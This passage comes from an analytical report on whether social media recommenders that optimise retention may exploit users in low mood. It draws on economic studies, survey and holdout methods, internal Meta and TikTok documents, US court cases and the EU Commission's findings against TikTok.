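Between the first row and the second, use more than doubles and nearly all the value disappears. A visit is still slightly better than no visit, so the user keeps coming back. Retention would fall only in the third row, where a user who understood her own behaviour would quit. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the platform might discover the excess only after she has left. They consider this all-or-nothing response too simple, and in their model users visit gradually less often as sessions become less useful.

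Use and value can also diverge when a user isn't acting on impulse. Ten items worth 3 each would leave her with a net value of 20, while five items worth 8 each would leave her with 35 in half the time. A system that rewards minutes would still score the longer session higher.

The model also suggests why quitting may protect people in low mood less well than others. People decide whether to quit based on what else they could do, and low mood can make seeing friends or going for a run seem less worthwhile. If a user's alternatives seem worth 0.8 per item instead of 1, the session in the third row appears to be worth 30 − 27.2 = 2.8. She would then keep returning to a feed that she would abandon in a neutral mood, although the feed hasn't improved. This is an inference from the model, and it is unknown whether low mood makes people less likely to leave an app.

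Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much app use people would rather avoid. They ran a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, whose phones recorded which apps they used and for how long. They paid some participants to use social media less for about three weeks, and gave some a tool for limiting their own future screen time. The paid participants kept using social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. Those given the tool cut their use without being paid to, which suggests that they had been using these apps more than they wanted to.

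Allcott and colleagues combine these results with an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure depends on the model and refers to time spent rather than return visits.

Return visits can be impulsive, even though opening an app takes an action while the next video can start by itself. Agarwal and colleagues include picking up the phone to check for notifications among their examples of impulsive responses. Habit affects visits too. If use this week makes use next week more likely, some later visits reflect earlier visits rather than anything the person still values.

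Return visits probably share more or less of the problem depending on how they are measured. A single impulsive check of the phone can shorten returning time. Impulses have less effect on whether someone uses the app at all in a given month, but a person whose visits had lost nearly all their value, as in the second row of the table, would still count as retained. A company can't avoid both weaknesses just by choosing a different interval.

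### Surveys, holdout groups and the people who leave

One remedy is to ask people what they value and rank content by their answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, and YouTube's satisfaction reward is a published example. Facebook predicted whether people would call a political post "worth your time". In a 15-day test in 2020, using these predictions reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

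Predictions of users' answers are often weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model accounts for about 4% of the variation. The question's wording also matters, since "worth your time" is such a low standard that it doesn't separate good posts from very good ones.

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but the review found no clear public evidence of this. If the correlation were strong and held for people in low mood, a company could reasonably use retention in place of surveys. If it held only on average, the company would still need to check those people separately. YouTube did something similar when it designed a change around the 5% of users who saw the most content it considers unhealthy, instead of around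 the average user.

Companies can measure long-run effects with holdout groups, which are randomly chosen users whom they exempt from changes for a long period. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that platforms such as Facebook use these groups to measure the combined effect of many changes, and uses a nine-year experiment there to study how ads affect the value people get. If a company also asks users in such an experiment how much they value the service, it can test whether use and value move together.

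Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts for at least twelve months, publish the combined results and submit them to independent audit. The length matters because, as *Evaluating for the long term* reports, measures such as daily active users are especially likely to change in size after an experiment of ordinary length ends. Even a year may be too short for some effects, since Facebook reported its reversal after two years.

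Longer tests also give more people time to leave, which distorts surveys of those who remain. Cunningham and colleagues describe surveys that ask users about their last session when they next open the app. These surveys miss anyone whose last session made them quit for good.

Suppose 80 of the 100 users in a control group are satisfied, and all 100 stay. In the treatment group, also 100 users, a new feed cuts the number of satisfied users to 76, and half of the other 24 leave before the survey. Of the 88 who remain, 76 are satisfied, or 86%. The new feed appears to have raised satisfaction by six percentage points, but it lowered satisfaction by four.

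A company can reduce this bias by following everyone it originally assigned to each group and contacting a sample of those who left. If none of them reply, it can still calculate the range of possible satisfaction rates. With 12 people missing, the treatment group's rate could be anywhere from 76%, if all 12 were dissatisfied, to 88%, if all were satisfied. That range includes the control group's 80%, so the company couldn't tell whether the new feed had made people more or less satisfied.

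## Internal documents, court findings and regulators' decisions

In December 2021, the New York Times reported on an internal document in which TikTok named retention and time spent as goals for its video feed, both meant to increase daily active users. The document also gave a simplified ranking formula, a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time. TikTok could therefore pursue retention as a company goal while scoring each video by viewers' immediate response.

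This is direct evidence that TikTok aimed at retention. It doesn't show whether TikTok trained any model on later visits, as Kuaishou did with RLUR. Showing that a platform's design harmed its users would require separate evidence, as would showing that a learned policy kept people in low mood because this increased their use.

### What Meta and TikTok knew

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the company put profit before safety. He said Meta focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental well-being (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's record at the same trial.

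Béjar's testimony supports the claim that Meta aimed to increase return visits and time spent. If he is right, Meta also tolerated some harm while pursuing them. Tolerating harm does not mean that the harm increased use, since a company might accept that its app makes some people miserable even if those people then use it less.

Jurors in an earlier Los Angeles trial saw internal Meta messages, including an email in which employees worried about the effect of a beauty filter on teenage girls. City AM's *16 hours on social media is an ‘addiction’* describes these messages and other Meta research that a New York University team has catalogued. In one note, a Meta data scientist compared intermittent rewards to slot machines and wrote that they create behaviours "especially hard to extinguish, even when they provide little reward".

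If that is true of social media, people may keep returning after they stop getting much from their visits. The note therefore weakens the argument that users who get nothing from an app will leave it. However, the note is a general statement about psychology, not a measurement of what Meta's users did when they felt low.

According to City AM, Meta's research also found that 3.1% of Facebook users exceeded the company's own threshold for "severe problematic use". Even a group this small could matter commercially. If these people spent twice as long on the service as everyone else, they would account for about 6% of all time spent, and cutting their use by a third would lower the total by 2%. That drop is larger than most of the gains in the YouTube and Kuaishou tests, so a change that helped this group could look like a serious failure in an ordinary launch test.

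In another of Meta's studies, almost a third of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram made this worse. Their answers are evidence that Meta had reason to suspect harm to vulnerable users. They can't establish how much of the harm Instagram caused, and they don't show whether the girls then used it more or less.

Meta has typically replied that more teenagers report benefits than harms. The New York University researchers call this misleading, because a product can benefit most people and still seriously harm many others.

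TikTok knew something about the risk of repeatedly showing users sad or otherwise harmful content. It developed a feed change meant to reduce this repetition, but withheld it from a control group of about 10% of its users. An internal TikTok review found that the group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). He had viewed a stream of videos related to sadness and suicide.

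A control group is a normal way to test whether a safety feature works, and the review does not establish that the feature would have prevented his death or that TikTok withheld it to protect its usage figures. But the comparison could be directly relevant to the incentive. If people with the feature felt better and came back less often, repeated exposure would have been bringing people back to TikTok while making them feel worse. Martin gives no figures for mood or use in either group.

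### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a lawsuit brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM or Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

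This was a civil finding of negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The jurors decided that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm, though not necessarily the only cause. The Los Angeles Times article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes the verdict as finding that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

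Her lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll, which gives a feed no natural end, and autoplay, which starts the next video by itself. Their legal reason was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that shields companies from liability for what other people post. That protection would have been much more likely to cover a case about which videos a recommender chose than one about scrolling.

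The verdict therefore supports the claim that design harmed one user, but it provides very little evidence that a policy learned to exploit low mood. Infinite scroll works the same way whether the videos are gloomy or cheerful, and the jury could find it negligent without deciding what either company had trained its recommender to maximize.

Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt argued that the plaintiff's difficulties came from childhood trauma, and the company maintains that no single app can explain teenagers' mental health. Trauma makes it hard to tell how much an app contributed to one person's difficulties. But it doesn't rule out a contribution, because someone already distressed may be more likely to use a feed as an escape and more easily affected by what it shows them.

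According to Quynh Hoang, a lecturer in marketing and consumption at the University of Leicester, Mosseri testified in Los Angeles that it is important "to differentiate between clinical addiction and problematic use", and pointed out that psychology has no official diagnosis of social media addiction. The distinction is reasonable, because someone who often scrolls until two in the morning against her own intentions has a problem with her use but may not have the loss of control that a clinician would call addiction.

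It doesn't settle whether a retention objective is harmful, though. The objective counts her visits the same whether or not she has a diagnosis. An incentive to keep people in low mood would require only a modest change in behaviour across many users, even if none of them were clinically addicted or depressed.

In early June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied both companies' requests for a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube filed its own less than a week later. AP (2026) reports that the companies would submit their arguments later, and that one of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it is a video service, not a social media platform. An appeals court could overturn the verdict on a legal ground such as Section 230 without deciding whether the design caused harm.

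### The states' case against Meta

Béjar and Mosseri testified in a federal trial against Meta that opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused the company of deliberately designing features that addict children and of concealing the harm. Meta settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. Ortutay reports a $17 billion agreement with 47 states, while The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) gives a total of up to $18 billion for nearly every state and territory.

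The trial ended without a verdict, so the settlement is not a finding that Meta's design harmed anyone. The testimony is still evidence about the company's aims, but no jury weighed it against Meta's full defence.

The proposed terms would change some of what Meta can gain from children's use. They include a hard cap on daily time, enforced pauses, and no push notifications during school hours on weekdays. If the cap were an hour and low mood would otherwise lengthen a boy's daily use from 50 minutes to 70, Meta would gain at most 10 extra minutes instead of 20. The cap would limit visits less, because low mood could still bring him back more often for shorter sessions. Ortutay lists no term that changes what the recommender is trained to maximize.

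A second Los Angeles trial over individual claims began with jury selection in late October. The plaintiffs were two teenagers who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. Meta settled with both, which left Snap as the only defendant.

### The European Commission and TikTok

European regulators have looked more closely at the recommender itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable steps against those risks. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

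In February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It argued that constantly rewarding people with new content puts them into an "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. It also said that TikTok had disregarded possible signs of compulsion in its risk assessment, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it.

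Kuaishou counted a rise in how often people opened its app as a success for RLUR, but the Commission treats frequent opening as a possible sign of compulsion. It accuses TikTok of failing to investigate this risk properly, but does not allege that every frequent user is compulsive.

TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission issued a second set of findings, about protections for minors' accounts. In September it proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The word "solely" could matter a great deal, because large platforms already mix other signals into their ranking formulas.

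The third set of findings, on 6 November, concerns "rabbit holes", in which a feed shows someone more and more of the same kind of video. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image as subjects that can become harmful when endlessly repeated. According to the Commission, when a user watches or likes such a video, the system treats this as interest and recommends more. Report's *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026) adds that repeated exposure may increase sadness and anxiety, and that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's request to see less of something.

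If the Commission confirms this account in its final decision, that will support the claim that the feed's design puts users' mental health at risk. The Commission doesn't have to prove how much harm each user suffered, because the legal duty concerns risk.

The account also fits the first of the four conditions, that a feed changes mood. But myopic ranking could produce the same loop, as it does for users in low mood in the two-mood example. To show that a policy exploited low mood, the Commission would also need evidence that the resulting mood increased later use and that TikTok's system had learned from that increase.

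Officials said they had examined internal documents and data and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose legal videos that didn't break TikTok's rules, so their case depends on repetition rather than the harm from any one clip. They have kept their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. According to Martin, one official said the tests had not required access to the exact algorithm. Such tests can show how a feed handles sad videos, but they are much weaker evidence of what reward the recommender is trained to maximise.

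TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The Commission had already found, however, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. TikTok can still challenge the evidence, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services before it decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*.

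The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations and to rely more on what people explicitly ask for. This would probably weaken the loop the Commission describes, because lingering on a sad video would no longer lead to more of them. It might not remove an incentive based on return visits. If TikTok chose its ranking weights by their effect on retention, and sad videos brought some people back sooner, the system could still favour those videos through likes, comments or other signals.
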